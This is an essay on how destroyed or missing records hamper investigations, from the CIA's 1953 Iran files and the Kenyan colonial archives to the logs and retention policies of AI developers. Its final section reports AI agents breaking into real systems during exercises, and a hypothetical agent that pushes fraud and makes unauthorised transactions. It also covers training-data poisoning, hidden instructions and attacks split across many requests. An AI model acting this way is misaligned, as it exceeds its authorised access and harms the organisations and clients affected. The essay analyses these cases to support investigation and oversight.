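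### The CIA's files on the 1953 coup in Iran

In August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. Two CIA directors promised in the early 1990s to release the agency's files on the operation. Weiner (1997), in *CIA Destroyed Files on 1953 Iran Coup*, reported that the directors had not known that only about one cubic foot of paper was left. A CIA official told him that in the early 1960s the keepers of the files had heard that "their safes were too full" and needed clearing. Nick Cullather, a historian who had worked at the agency, blamed a "culture of destruction" that secrecy had produced, but said there was no grand conspiracy.

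The Office of the Historian's *Sources*, a note to the State Department's 2017 volume of documents on the coup, traces what happened to the operation's cables. In 1961 or 1962, the CIA division responsible for Iran cleared out its cables before moving to a new headquarters. Staff recalled first checking that another office had copies on microfilm. In 1977, the National Archives approved a retention schedule that let the CIA destroy the microfilm once it was 20 years old. Both sets are now gone, though no document confirms that anyone destroyed the microfilm under that schedule, because the agency kept records of such routine destruction for only five years.

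A few cables survived as typed transcripts. In the late 1970s, while the microfilm still existed, a CIA historian found the relevant frames and typed them out because the film was too poor to use. Some accounts mention more than 100 of these transcripts. The CIA now has 68, and the State Department can't find the set it received. The department's historians published 21 of the cables in 2017, including at least one whose transcript is no longer among the 68.

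The CIA told the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) that the lost papers had been working files and other material it was entitled to throw away. NARA's inspection report, *Records Management in the Central Intelligence Agency* (2000), concluded that the destruction was unauthorised because no schedule in force between 1959 and 1963 allowed the disposal of records about covert action. This finding does not establish the CIA's motive. The report also criticised the agency for classifying most of its retention schedules in full, which it said served only to "create misperceptions and arouse suspicion".

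Most of the operational cables sent from 16 to 19 August during the 1953 coup in Iran are gone, according to Malcolm Byrne's *New Documents about 1953 Iran Coup Enliven Regime Change Debate* (2017). Over those days, the CIA's team in Tehran recovered from a failed first attempt. A 200-page internal history from 1954 covers the period in detail, but its author, Donald Wilber, was not in Tehran. The CIA fought a lawsuit seeking that history and one other, and released one sentence from their 339 pages (Byrne 2000). The public can read Wilber's account because a former official leaked it to the *New York Times*. Britain's files on the coup remain closed. Historians still argue about how far Iranians, rather than foreign agents, brought Mosaddegh down, and the missing cables were the records most likely to show who did what.

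The CIA's files on its 1954 coup in Guatemala survived because an author sued for them in 1982. Cullather learned from them that the agency had told President Eisenhower only one of its rebels had died, when at least 43 had. Nobody can say whether the Iran cables contained anything similar.

### Bletchley Park

During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park, an estate north-west of London, read large numbers of German messages encrypted with the Enigma machine or with a more complex machine that the German high command used. Around nine thousand people worked there in early 1945, and almost all of them kept silent about it for nearly thirty years. Britain kept the work secret because it wanted to go on reading other countries' messages, and governments that learned how it had broken German ciphers would have strengthened their own.

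Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of the decoded messages, made the secret widely known with his 1974 book *The Ultra Secret*, which he wrote mostly from memory. He claimed that Churchill knew in advance of the bombing of Coventry in 1940 and let it happen to protect the secret. Historians gained access to the files from the late 1970s and found that they did not support this claim.

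Much of the war's history needed revision. Earlier historians of the Battle of the Atlantic could not report that the Admiralty had often steered convoys around German submarines because it was reading the submarines' orders. In North Africa, British commanders had often known Rommel's plans and the routes of his supply ships, so some decisions that had been put down to good judgement were the result of this intelligence. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley veteran who became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, estimated that the codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can test that estimate, but historians who did not know about the codebreaking could not have debated it before 1974.

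The history of computing changed too. Textbooks had treated ENIAC, an American machine finished in 1945, as the first large electronic computer. Colossus, which the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers designed to help break the high command's cipher, had been running at Bletchley since early 1944. It could do fewer kinds of work than ENIAC, but historians now usually call it the first programmable electronic computer. The government did not release photographs of it until 1975.

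Historians could correct these accounts from the files that Britain had kept closed, but other evidence was gone. Workers dismantled eight of the ten Colossus machines after the war and the last two around 1960. Flowers burned the drawings in a furnace, as ordered. In the 1990s the engineer Tony Sale and his team built a working replica with no original to compare it with. They relied on a handful of photographs, scraps of circuit diagrams engineers had kept against the rules, and the memories of Flowers and his colleagues. Staff also burned many of the codebreakers' daily working papers. In 2013 builders restoring one of the huts found some that had been used to block draughts in the roof, including the only known examples of the punched sheets used in one of Alan Turing's methods. For most days, historians probably can't trace how the codebreakers reached a solution or what they tried first.

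Long closure also costs historians the witnesses. Turing died in 1954, twenty years before anyone could have interviewed him openly about this work.

### The 1973 fire

A fire near St Louis, Missouri, caused a far larger loss that had nothing to do with secrecy. It broke out on 12 July 1973 on the top floor of the National Personnel Records Center, which held the service files of former American soldiers and airmen. The storage floors had no sprinklers. The National Archives puts the loss at 16 to 18 million files. The fire destroyed about 80 per cent of the files for Army personnel discharged between 1912 and 1960, and about 75 per cent of those for Air Force personnel discharged between 1947 and 1964 whose surnames came after Hubbard in the alphabet. The centre had no duplicates or microfilm copies of the files, and no full index. Investigators never established the cause.

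Staff salvaged about 6.5 million burnt or soaked files and dried many of them in a vacuum chamber. They began to rebuild the essentials of the other files from pay vouchers, hospital admission records, unit rosters, veterans' old benefit claims and other records held elsewhere. These sources can usually show that a person served, when, and on what terms they left, but they seldom replace a full medical history or an officer's assessments.

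The staff could rebuild files because many offices held records of a soldier's service, and because they could openly ask those offices and the veterans for copies. The CIA divided its operational files so that officers saw only what they needed for their own work. Few people therefore knew which Iran cables existed, and nobody outside the agency could supply copies. DeLara faced a different problem, because a pay voucher can prove that a soldier was in Iraq but can't show that insurgents attacked his convoy if nobody wrote a report.

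### Files missing from the UK National Archives

At the end of 2017, Ian Cobain reported in *The Guardian* that almost 1,000 files had gone missing from the National Archives in London after government departments borrowed them. Some of the files concerned Northern Ireland, the Falklands and the Zinoviev letter, a forgery that damaged Britain's first Labour government in 1924. Politicians called for an investigation, and Amnesty International wanted a government-wide search. Critics had reason to be suspicious because the Foreign Office had admitted six years earlier to holding the colonial files removed under Operation Legacy.

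Daniel Lomas, in *Lost files, history thieves and contemporary British history*, called the affair a "cock-up, not conspiracy". He counted 626 missing loans in the archive's catalogue. Only 48 of them disappeared between July 2011 and July 2016, while the archive lost 372 files on its own premises in roughly the same period. The archive holds nearly 11 million records, according to The Conversation. Only one missing file concerned Northern Ireland, and only one, from the Treasury, concerned the Falklands. Others dealt with Norwich Airport and kneepads for coal miners.

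The range of dull subjects among the missing files, such as kneepads, is better evidence of carelessness than the low loss rate. Someone hiding a particular scandal would need to remove only a few files, so the overall loss rate would probably be tiny whether files were lost carelessly or removed deliberately. A stronger test would compare the missing files with all those that departments borrowed, about 23,000 between 2011 and 2014 alone, to see whether sensitive ones disappeared more often.

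Lomas also argued that governments that try to manipulate history fail, because historians can reconstruct events from foreign archives, private papers and the files of other departments. David Stafford wrote about Britain's wartime sabotage service while its own files were still closed. But historians know only of the attempts that failed. Lomas noted that about 5 per cent of government papers reach the archive, so most losses would not leave a gap in its catalogue.

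### When a gap is evidence of concealment

A missing record is evidence of concealment only to the extent that people with something to hide are more likely than others to lack records. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a unit is covering up a crime, and assumes that a unit doing so would have no records. If half of all innocent units also have no records, finding none raises the probability of a cover-up to only about 18 per cent. If just 1 per cent of innocent units have no records, the probability rises to about 92 per cent. Poor record-keeping across an army therefore makes the deliberate destruction of evidence harder to detect.

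Investigators can narrow down why records are missing by looking at what else disappeared and when. The St Louis fire destroyed files according to where they were shelved, regardless of what the soldiers had done. The special forces headquarters that wiped a laptop the day before police came for it is much harder to excuse. The loss of the Iran cables seems more innocent than the laptop case, because the office purged its files eight years after the coup and before a move. But the account of staff checking for duplicates rests on interviews that CIA historians conducted more than thirty years later, and the retention period for the paperwork that might have confirmed it had also expired.

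A record holder's response to a loss also affects how much outsiders can check. In 2000 the CIA accidentally destroyed 97 personnel files. Its director, George Tenet, reported the accident to the Archivist in *Letter to John W. Carlin from George J. Tenet*, describing what the files had contained and which parts the agency had rebuilt. An outsider can check parts of such a report, for example by asking the former employees. Hegseth's refusal to discuss the second Signal chat gave investigators nothing to check. A refusal does not prove concealment, because it can have a legitimate reason such as legal advice, but it does not remove the suspicion either.

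Investigators do not always need to determine motive. The inspector general could establish that Hegseth's office broke the 20-day rule without deciding why, and McHugh had to answer to Congress for records that his units had simply failed to keep. In both cases, a law already specified which records should exist.

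## How historians reconstruct events from what survives

When the main record of an event is missing, historians look for evidence that other people kept, though each kind helps answer only some questions. Another office may have a copy, an accountant may have filed the bills, or a foreign government may have written its own account.

### Copies held elsewhere

A copy is the best substitute for a lost original because it contains the same words. In June 1957 Kenya's attorney-general, Eric Griffiths-Jones, wrote a memorandum authorising guards to use force on detainees and, as a last resort, to knock a resisting man unconscious. One copy ended up in the National Archives in London, which opened it in the 1980s, according to The Conversation's *It makes a good story*. Historians could read it more than twenty years before the government admitted that it was hiding other files from Kenya. A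 historian with two copies can also compare them to check for tampering. But a copy usually lacks the notes that later readers wrote on the original, and officials send copies only to people they want to inform.

Whether a document survives depends partly on how many copies exist and who controls them. Suppose that each of *n* copies survives with probability *s*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one survives is then 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. If *s* is 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, a single copy has a 30 per cent chance of surviving, but with five copies the chance that at least one survives is about 83 per cent.

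Suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance that someone orders the destruction of every copy and that the order reaches them all. The chance that at least one copy survives falls to 15 per cent with one copy and about 42 per cent with five. Making more copies cannot raise it above 50 per cent, because the order would reach those too. If an independent custodian beyond the reach of the order holds one of the five copies, the chance rises to about 57 per cent.

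Secret documents are less likely to survive because fewer people receive copies and the copies usually belong to one authority. In 1957, Malaya's colonial papers were burned in Singapore. Nine years later, officials in Britain destroyed the Colonial Office's own files on law and order during the Malayan Emergency, the guerrilla war that began in 1948, because they did not consider the files worth preserving. The same government controlled both sets of files, even though they were on different continents.

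An independent custodian can preserve evidence for others without meaning to. A bank keeps its own record of a customer's payments, and the target of a computer attack may have its own logs. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had such logs when AI agents broke into it in 2026.

### The archives of allies and opponents

Foreign governments are often the most useful custodians of sensitive records because officials at home cannot order them to destroy anything. In October 1956 British, French and Israeli representatives met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, and signed a plan for Israel to attack Egypt so that Britain and France could intervene as apparent peacemakers. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, was alarmed that anyone had written the plan down. He sent officials back to Paris to have the copies destroyed, but the Israelis had already taken theirs home. In December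 Eden told Parliament that his government had not known in advance that Israel would attack. The British and French copies are gone, but the Israeli copy became public in 1996 and proves that Eden lied.

The Protocol of Sèvres establishes what Britain, France and Israel agreed in 1956, but not what Eden told each of his ministers about it. It became public only forty years later, because an ally can keep a record closed for its own reasons.

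Opponents have more reason to publish, but that motive also makes people less inclined to believe them. In April 1943 Germany announced that it had found mass graves of Polish officers at Katyn, in occupied Russia, and accused the Soviet Union of killing them. The accusation was true, but the Nazi government had an obvious interest in making it, and Moscow denied responsibility until 1990. Historians could not fully settle the matter until Russia released the Soviet leadership's order for the killings in 1992.

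### Registers and destruction certificates

A register or a destruction certificate can also help date a loss. Mandy Banton, who spent 25 years as a colonial records specialist at the National Archives in London, gave an example in the VICE interview *Here’s What the British Government Has Been Hiding from You*. A Foreign Office email from 2012 mentions a 1980s list that records Kenya boxes 668 to 678 as destroyed. Nobody outside the government knows what the boxes contained, but Banton inferred from the numbering that they had been in London and that officials destroyed them there in about 1980 or 1981.

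If she is right, British officials were still destroying Kenyan files about 17 years after the country's independence, when there was no longer a handover to prepare for. A historian would not learn this from the files that survive. A certificate is weaker evidence that no copy remains, because the signer could vouch only for the papers in front of him and could also have signed for papers he had not burned.

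### MKULTRA and the finance folders

Accountants often keep financial papers apart from records of the work being funded, and sometimes only the financial papers survive. Between 1953 and 1964, the CIA project MKULTRA funded research into drugs, hypnosis and other ways of influencing behaviour. Some of its researchers gave people LSD without their knowledge. Frank Olson, a civilian Army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel window in 1953, about a week after unknowingly taking LSD at a meeting called by the CIA.

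In January 1973 the retiring head of the office that had run MKULTRA had the program's files destroyed, with the approval of the CIA's director, Richard Helms. Senate committees that investigated two years later had to rely mostly on a 1963 report by the agency's Inspector General, and could find nobody who remembered the details. Even the complete files would have had gaps, because CIA practice, according to the 1963 report, was "to maintain no records of the planning and approval of test programs". The quotation appears in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the transcript of a later hearing.

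One set of MKULTRA financial folders survived because someone had filed it in an unusual place. The CIA office involved normally kept a sensitive project's financial papers with its other files, where the staff clearing them out in 1973 would have found them. But in 1970, for reasons the CIA could not explain, the office's budget section had sent these folders to a records centre outside Washington with its own old papers. Staff searching for MKULTRA papers in 1975 also missed them because they did not look through the budget section's boxes.

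In March 1977 Frank Laubinger, a CIA employee answering freedom of information requests, checked every list of the office's stored papers and found seven boxes holding perhaps 8,000 pages. He told senators that the earlier search had been a "frantic effort", with the hallways full of boxes, and that a calmer, systematic search was likely to find things a rushed one had missed. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, said he was convinced that nobody had hidden the folders in 1975, but conceded he could not prove it.

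Most of the pages were vouchers, accounts and approvals for advances of money. Turner could tell the Senate from these records that MKULTRA had consisted of 149 subprojects, apart from some unrelated intelligence work. He could also identify 185 outside researchers and assistants and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges or universities and three prisons. At least six subprojects had involved tests on people who did not know they were being tested. The folders gave the locations and dates of the CIA's safe houses in New York and San Francisco, where some of this testing took place.

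But no paper named anyone whom the researchers had drugged without their knowledge, so the government had no list of people to warn or compensate. In three subprojects, the CIA could not determine what kind of work it had paid for. Other papers showed that the agency had secretly given $375,000 towards a private hospital's new building. The federal government matched the money, believing it was a private gift. The agreement reserved a sixth of the space for the CIA. When Senator Richard Schweiker asked what the agency had done there, Turner replied that there was no factual evidence: "It is just missing." The papers covered the planning and the payment, but no report described what happened after the building opened.

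Laubinger then reasoned that a successor project, MKSEARCH, would have used the same accounting procedures. He searched the budget files at the office's headquarters and found the MKSEARCH folders that August, as the CIA's *Statement of Director of Central Intelligence* (1977) describes. They covered 12 research grants but also contained almost no information about the work itself. Turner called the agency's understanding of MKSEARCH "fragmented and incomplete".

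Some people could still use the financial evidence to seek a remedy. After the press named Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist in Montreal, as one of the researchers the CIA had funded, several of his former patients sued the agency, which settled for $750,000 in 1988. They knew who had treated them and could describe what he did, whereas someone drugged in a San Francisco apartment might not have known who was responsible or what had been done. The CIA also gave the senators its list of researchers only on a classified basis, and in 1985 the Supreme Court allowed it to withhold many of the names from the public.

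### Testimony and private papers

Witnesses can describe events that nobody wrote down, or whose records officials have burned. In 1969 and 1970 several former Scots Guards told a newspaper, and then the police, that their patrol had deliberately shot unarmed villagers in Malaya in 1948. They described what they had done or seen themselves, and historians and courts usually trust such testimony most.

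Witnesses are less reliable about dates, and they seldom know what distant officials had learned. Paulo Nzili, a Kenyan who sued the British government over his treatment in detention, said that a police reserve officer had castrated him in September 1957. The camp he named may have closed, at least in part, that June. The government accepted that somebody had castrated him but questioned the date and the officer's identity. Wambugu Wa Nyingi, another claimant, remembered the colony's governor visiting his camp and said detainees had complained to the governor about beatings. *Mutua & Ors v FCO* (McCombe, 2012) records that Nyingi admitted under cross-examination that he had not heard the conversation himself, so his evidence could establish that the governor visited but not that he knew about the beatings.

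Letters and other private papers avoid some of these problems because people wrote them at the time. A historian of colonial violence described on OUPblog finding accounts of brutality in soldiers' letters home and in the archives of missionaries, the British Red Cross and the BBC. Miyonga's *Tin Trunks and Other Archives of Trauma* describes survivors of the war in Kenya who had kept official documents and photographs in boxes under their beds for sixty years. Colonial officials could not have purged these papers. They are most useful for showing how people lived through the war, and they rarely reveal who in the administration gave an order.

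### The Kenyan claimants and Hanslope Park

In 1952 Britain declared an emergency in Kenya to suppress Mau Mau, an armed movement, mostly of Kikuyu people, that fought for land and independence. In 2005 the historian Caroline Elkins published a book on the camps and heavily patrolled villages where the British confined some 1.5 million Kenyans (The Chronicle of Higher Education, 2016), and another historian, David Anderson, published a study of the war. Both concluded that the abuse of detainees had been systematic, and their books helped persuade the Kenya Human Rights Commission to look for survivors who might sue. Independent Kenya had also outlawed Mau Mau organisations until 2002 or 2003, so survivors had found it hard to discuss their treatment or to organise.

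Five of them sued the Foreign Office in London in June 2009. The department denied having any relevant files. It had also denied holding the removed colonial files when researchers made freedom of information requests in 2005 and 2006, according to the University of Cape Town (2015). But officials had shipped thousands of files home under Operation Legacy. These had been in government stores since the 1960s, and since 1994 at Hanslope Park, a secure site in Buckinghamshire. According to History Workshop, officials had occasionally consulted them, for example to research Britain's treatment of the Chagos Islanders on Diego Garcia.

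The historians advising the claimants overcame the denial with papers they found in Kenya's National Archives, proving that colonial officials had selected a large group of files for removal and that London had received them. Anderson told the court that some 300 boxes appeared to be missing, and a Foreign Office official, Edward Inglett, then traced them. In 2011 the Foreign Office admitted to holding about 1,500 files from Kenya and, soon afterwards, 8,800 from 37 former colonies. The total later rose to about 20,000.

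The Foreign Office said it had been unaware of the files. Anthony Cary, the former diplomat who reviewed the affair for the department, found that they had been a "sort of guilty secret", according to *FCO review on release of colonial records* (2011). Imperial & Global Forum's *Covering Up the Dark Side of Decolonisation* (2013) reported that Anderson doubted anyone could mislay more than 100 feet of files. Tony Badger, the historian who oversaw their release, told colleagues in a talk quoted by VICE News that the people who ran the archive "were determined that others should not know what they had".

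The evidence suggests that different staff, at different times, concealed the files or forgot about them. A 1999 Foreign Office minute told officials not to disclose the files' existence without permission, with the word "not" underlined three times. But for a time the files stood in a stack labelled "Hayes Classified Archive", which some staff assumed belonged to another agency. An official who denied in 2005 that the files existed may therefore have believed the denial was true.

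The disclosure undermined the government's main defence. By the time the court considered whether the claims had been brought too late, the government no longer disputed that the three remaining claimants had suffered torture. It still denied legal responsibility and argued that a fair trial was impossible after half a century. The three colonial secretaries of the period, the three military commanders and the governor were dead, and the government's lawyers said only men like them could have explained what the documents meant.

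The claimants replied that the documents were extensive enough to answer most of the questions. The documents included 2,000 pages of minutes from the councils that directed the war and 5,400 pages of memoranda. The claimants' side had inspected only about 40 per cent of the Hanslope papers, which included the records of a committee that had monitored serious complaints against the security forces from 1954. Staff had routinely sent the committee's papers to the Colonial Office, so these records could help show what officials in London knew.

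In October 2012 the judge, Richard McCombe, allowed the three claims to proceed. He thought the documents could give "a very full picture" of what was happening in government and the army. The relationship between the men who ran the camps and the British government was mainly a question of who controlled whom, which he believed a court could settle largely from written records. But he found that the Foreign Office had tried scrupulously to meet its duty to disclose documents during the lawsuit.

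The government appealed but settled in June 2013, agreeing to pay £19.9 million, including legal costs, to 5,228 Kenyans. The foreign secretary, William Hague, expressed regret and acknowledged that the colonial administration had tortured detainees. He continued to deny that the British government was legally liable, and no court ever ruled on how much responsibility London bore.

Court-ordered disclosure has practical limits too. A judge can order a party to produce only what it still holds, and the party's own lawyers usually make the first search. In this case they first judged relevance by file titles, which the claimants considered too crude. Disclosure also requires a claim the court will hear, brought by a living claimant or someone who can sue in a dead person's place. In 2018 another High Court judge rejected claims by about 40,000 more Kenyans after finding that the long delay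 had made a fair trial impossible. The government had conceded what happened to Nzili and Nyingi but not what happened to each of these claimants, and minutes of a war council could rarely prove an individual beating.

### How much the released files changed

Most historians think the Hanslope files added detail without overturning what they already knew. Cobain and colleagues reported in 2012 that Edward Hampshire of the National Archives called the first batch "gold dust", with an occasional nugget. Moffat describes a conference on the files where the overwhelming view was that they had given no reason to rewrite the story of Britain's withdrawal from empire. The historian on OUPblog called the revelations so far "incremental rather than revolutionary", and argued that the drama over secret files had obscured how much people in 1950s Britain knew about colonial violence.

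The Conversation made the sceptical case most fully. By the early 1990s, historians had used open files to publish books on the brutality in Kenya. Huw Bennett, another of the claimants' historians, also drew much of his evidence about the army's chain of command from open archives. The new files did little to settle the fiercest dispute about Elkins's book, which was over her suggestion that hundreds of thousands of Kikuyu might have died. On this view, the government's concealment of the files mattered in court as much as their contents.

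Anderson put more weight on the contents of the files. He told the court that they gave a clearer and more detailed view of the abuse in the camps and of what senior administrators knew. He, Elkins and Bennett also said that the files confirmed conclusions they had already reached. These judgements are largely compatible. A historian who already believes that officials in London knew about the abuse may learn little from another set of minutes, but those minutes can help determine whether a claimant's case goes to trial.

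Historians found little that surprised them in the surviving files, but they cannot tell from these whether the same is true of the missing ones. Colonial officials chose which papers to ship and which to burn, and they may have burned the worst.

The National Archives in London now holds the files and controls access to them. In early 2022 it withdrew the whole collection from readers without warning, after staff found labels warning of poisonous insecticide, and it gave no general explanation until the summer. Some researchers suspected a political motive, but Banton found no evidence of any reason other than the insecticide in the documents released later. Readers regained access that September. In 2023 the archive announced that it was digitising the collection, which it expected to produce more than two million images and take between five and ten years. It plans to give the national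 archives of each country concerned a copy of that country's files, so Kenya should eventually hold a copy of those that Britain removed. Many of the documents remain closed or redacted.

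## What records AI development leaves and how long they last

Unless someone intervenes, software deletes many records of an AI model's work for its users within weeks, much as Kirsch expected of digital business records. Developers keep other records, such as the weights of a released model, for years. An outsider's chance of reconstructing an incident therefore depends on which records they need and how soon someone asks the holder to keep them.

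### The records and their holders

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an invented incident in which a financial advice firm uses an AI agent that runs on another company's model. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have planted bad examples in the model's training data, or a false document in the database the agent consults. A message may have contained hidden instructions. The provider may have updated the model, or the checks on the transaction tool may have been too weak. These causes can look alike from outside, and an investigator needs different records to tell them apart.

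The shortest-lived evidence is in the memory of the chips that run an AI model. While the model writes a reply, the chips hold the intermediate results of its calculations, including a "key-value cache" that saves them from reprocessing the whole text for each new word. A specialist could use these results to study how the model arrived at a particular answer, but the chips soon overwrite them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, may keep an encrypted copy of the cache on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts.

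The assembled prompt is all the text the model received. A client sees only their own message, but software adds the firm's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any documents it has retrieved. If a planted document caused the bad advice, it would be in the assembled prompt. This text is usually discarded after the request unless someone has arranged to log it.

A transcript is usually the best evidence of what an agent did on someone else's computer, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent did it. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have had no internet access. The company first said that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were simulated, but later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's written reasoning alone.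 Further tests suggested that the reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

An investigator who has the weights can run the model again, compare it with an earlier checkpoint or look for a planted backdoor. Training lineage, which records the data, settings and steps that produced the model, may show where a behaviour came from. Evaluation results show what the developer knew about the model before release. Staff messages and memos show who decided to train or release it, and what information they relied on. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's inventory of technical evidence omits evaluation results and staff messages, but a court deciding whether a company had been careless would probably need both.

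| Record | What it can help establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory during a reply | How the model computed an answer | The company running the chips |
| Assembled prompt | Everything the model was reading when it replied | The business that built the product, and the provider if it logs requests |
| Inference logs | What a user asked, what the model replied, and when | The provider, and sometimes the business customer |
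| Agent transcripts | Which actions an agent took, and in what order | Whoever ran the agent |
| Weights and checkpoints | Whether the model tends to repeat the behaviour | The developer, or anyone if the developer published them |
| Training data and lineage | Where a behaviour may have come from | The developer, and sometimes its data suppliers |
| Evaluation results | What the developer knew about the risks | The developer, and any outside testers |
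| Staff messages and memos | Who made a decision, and why | The developer |

The person harmed does not appear in the last column unless they were also the user or customer. They may still have evidence of their own, such as a bank statement or the logs of a server that an agent attacked.

### The order of volatility

Digital investigators traditionally collect the evidence that will vanish soonest, starting with a computer's memory and ending with archived disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the most to the least volatile:

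1. Working memory in the chips running the model.
2. The assembled prompt.
3. Network traffic and tool commands in transit.
4. The memory of the server running the agent software.
5. Inference logs.
6. The database from which the model retrieves documents.
7. Agent transcripts and any notes the agent saves for later.
8. Checkpoints and weights.
9. Training data and lineage.

An investigator can usually capture the first three only if somebody set up recording before the incident. Existing logs are easy to copy, but a copy of the document database shows its state on the day of copying, which may be after someone has removed the false entry.

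The order describes how quickly evidence disappears when nobody intervenes, not how long a holder will choose to keep it. Colonial paper files were also very durable, but officials deliberately burned them in oil drums, and a developer can likewise choose to delete a training dataset.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the most durable evidence is often the best for explaining why a model misbehaved, but that the people first affected can seldom reach it. They call this the "volatility reachability inversion". In their invented incident, the model's provider traces the bad advice to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The advice firm compares its prompts, documents and tool records, and shows that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. It has medium confidence in its findings. A regulator has only the harmful outputs and whatever the companies hand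 over, and a client who lost money would start with even less. The regulator later learns that the provider has already updated the model. It can show that the advice was systematically harmful, but it cannot show why.

The pattern is plausible, but the example works only if the provider's evidence would supply an answer. Anthropic had its own models and training data to examine after the break-ins, and still could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Outsiders who cannot see the training records may therefore lose less than the inversion suggests. They also do not always need those records, since someone whose files an agent deleted can learn a lot from the transcript if they ask for it before it expires.

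METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to have much the same access as the developer. According to The Decoder, this would include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and doing automated searches of the training data.

### Why replay may fail

An investigator with good logs and the right weights can give the model the same prompt again, but it may reply differently. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and software normally picks among them at random. One different word near the start can lead an agent to act differently for hours. Recording the settings and the starting point of the random choices helps, though small rounding differences between servers can still change the reply.

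Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one run in a thousand. An investigator who replays the task 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no harmful action (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Harmless replays are therefore poor evidence that the original incident did not happen.

Replaying an incident can reveal things that its transcript does not. After its own incidents, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them. One internal research model had stopped its attack after working out that the internet was real, but in most reruns it carried on. The transcript alone would have made the model look more cautious than it was, but it was still needed to show that the real attack stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised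 the attack. Such experiments require both the transcripts and the weights, and few people outside the developer have both.

Outsiders also have to know which model they are testing. A provider may update a model or send requests to a different one without telling customers, and the documents and websites that an agent consulted may have changed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue for version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model and settings that produced it. Sometimes the model is unavailable. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either.

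### Retention clocks and user deletion

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary ChatGPT conversations stay in a user's account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then normally erases them within 30 days. The company may keep "temporary" chats, which do not appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days. It makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats it has already separated from the user's identity.

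Anthropic also erases deleted consumer chats within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my data?* lists several longer periods. The company may keep chats, without identifying details, for up to five years if the user allows it to train on them. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, it keeps the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. Google deletes activity in its Gemini apps after 18 months unless the user chooses a different period. In a version of its privacy notice, Google (2025) also said that if human reviewers had read a chat, it kept the chat for up to three years, even if the user deleted it.

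These rules mostly let users decide whether to keep their conversations. That is reasonable for someone who asked about an illness, but someone who used a chatbot to plan a fraud can also delete the chat, and the victim has no say. The main safeguard is the developer's flagging system, which keeps suspicious chats for longer. Developers sometimes use the same system to block requests, so if it fails to flag a harmful conversation, they may neither stop it nor keep the evidence.

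When business customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of the traffic for up to 30 days by default, unless the law or a need to prevent harm requires longer. It keeps some other material, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, until the customer deletes it. Anthropic deletes most such traffic within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. These periods cover customers' data, so an outsider cannot learn from them how long either company keeps its own evaluation results, training records or staff messages.

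Whether keeping logs for 30 days is long enough depends on how quickly people notice harm. Suppose the delay before someone notices an incident is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days, so that short delays are the most common but a few are very long. The probability that someone notices within *T* days is then 1 − e^(−*T*/60). At the time of noticing, 30-day logs would still exist for about 39 per cent of incidents, compared with about 78 per cent for 90-day logs and 95 per cent for 180-day logs.

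The person who notices an incident must also find out who holds the log and persuade them not to delete it. If that takes another 14 days, the 30-day logs survive for only about 23 per cent of incidents, and the 180-day logs for about 94 per cent.

Some incidents take much longer to discover. One of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Even a 180-day retention period would have ended by then. Anthropic could identify the incident only because it had kept its test transcripts longer than it keeps most business customers' traffic. The EU's AI Act sets minimum retention periods for the logs of some high-risk systems, but many logs have no such minimum.

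### Zero data retention and Anthropic's 30-day rule

Under zero data retention, an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts and replies after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they have promised to keep their clients' information confidential. Some records may still exist, because the customer can keep its own logs and some of OpenAI's features store data even with zero retention switched on. OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, since American law requires it to report such material.

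In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep prompts and replies from its most capable models, then Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 30 days. The rule also covered businesses that had previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one gets through, and each might look harmless by itself. By default no employee could read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a log they could not alter recorded each access.

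Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests because it did not want to expose its private questions. The rule, which preserved evidence of misuse, therefore left the public without one independent evaluation. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might damage its business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks".

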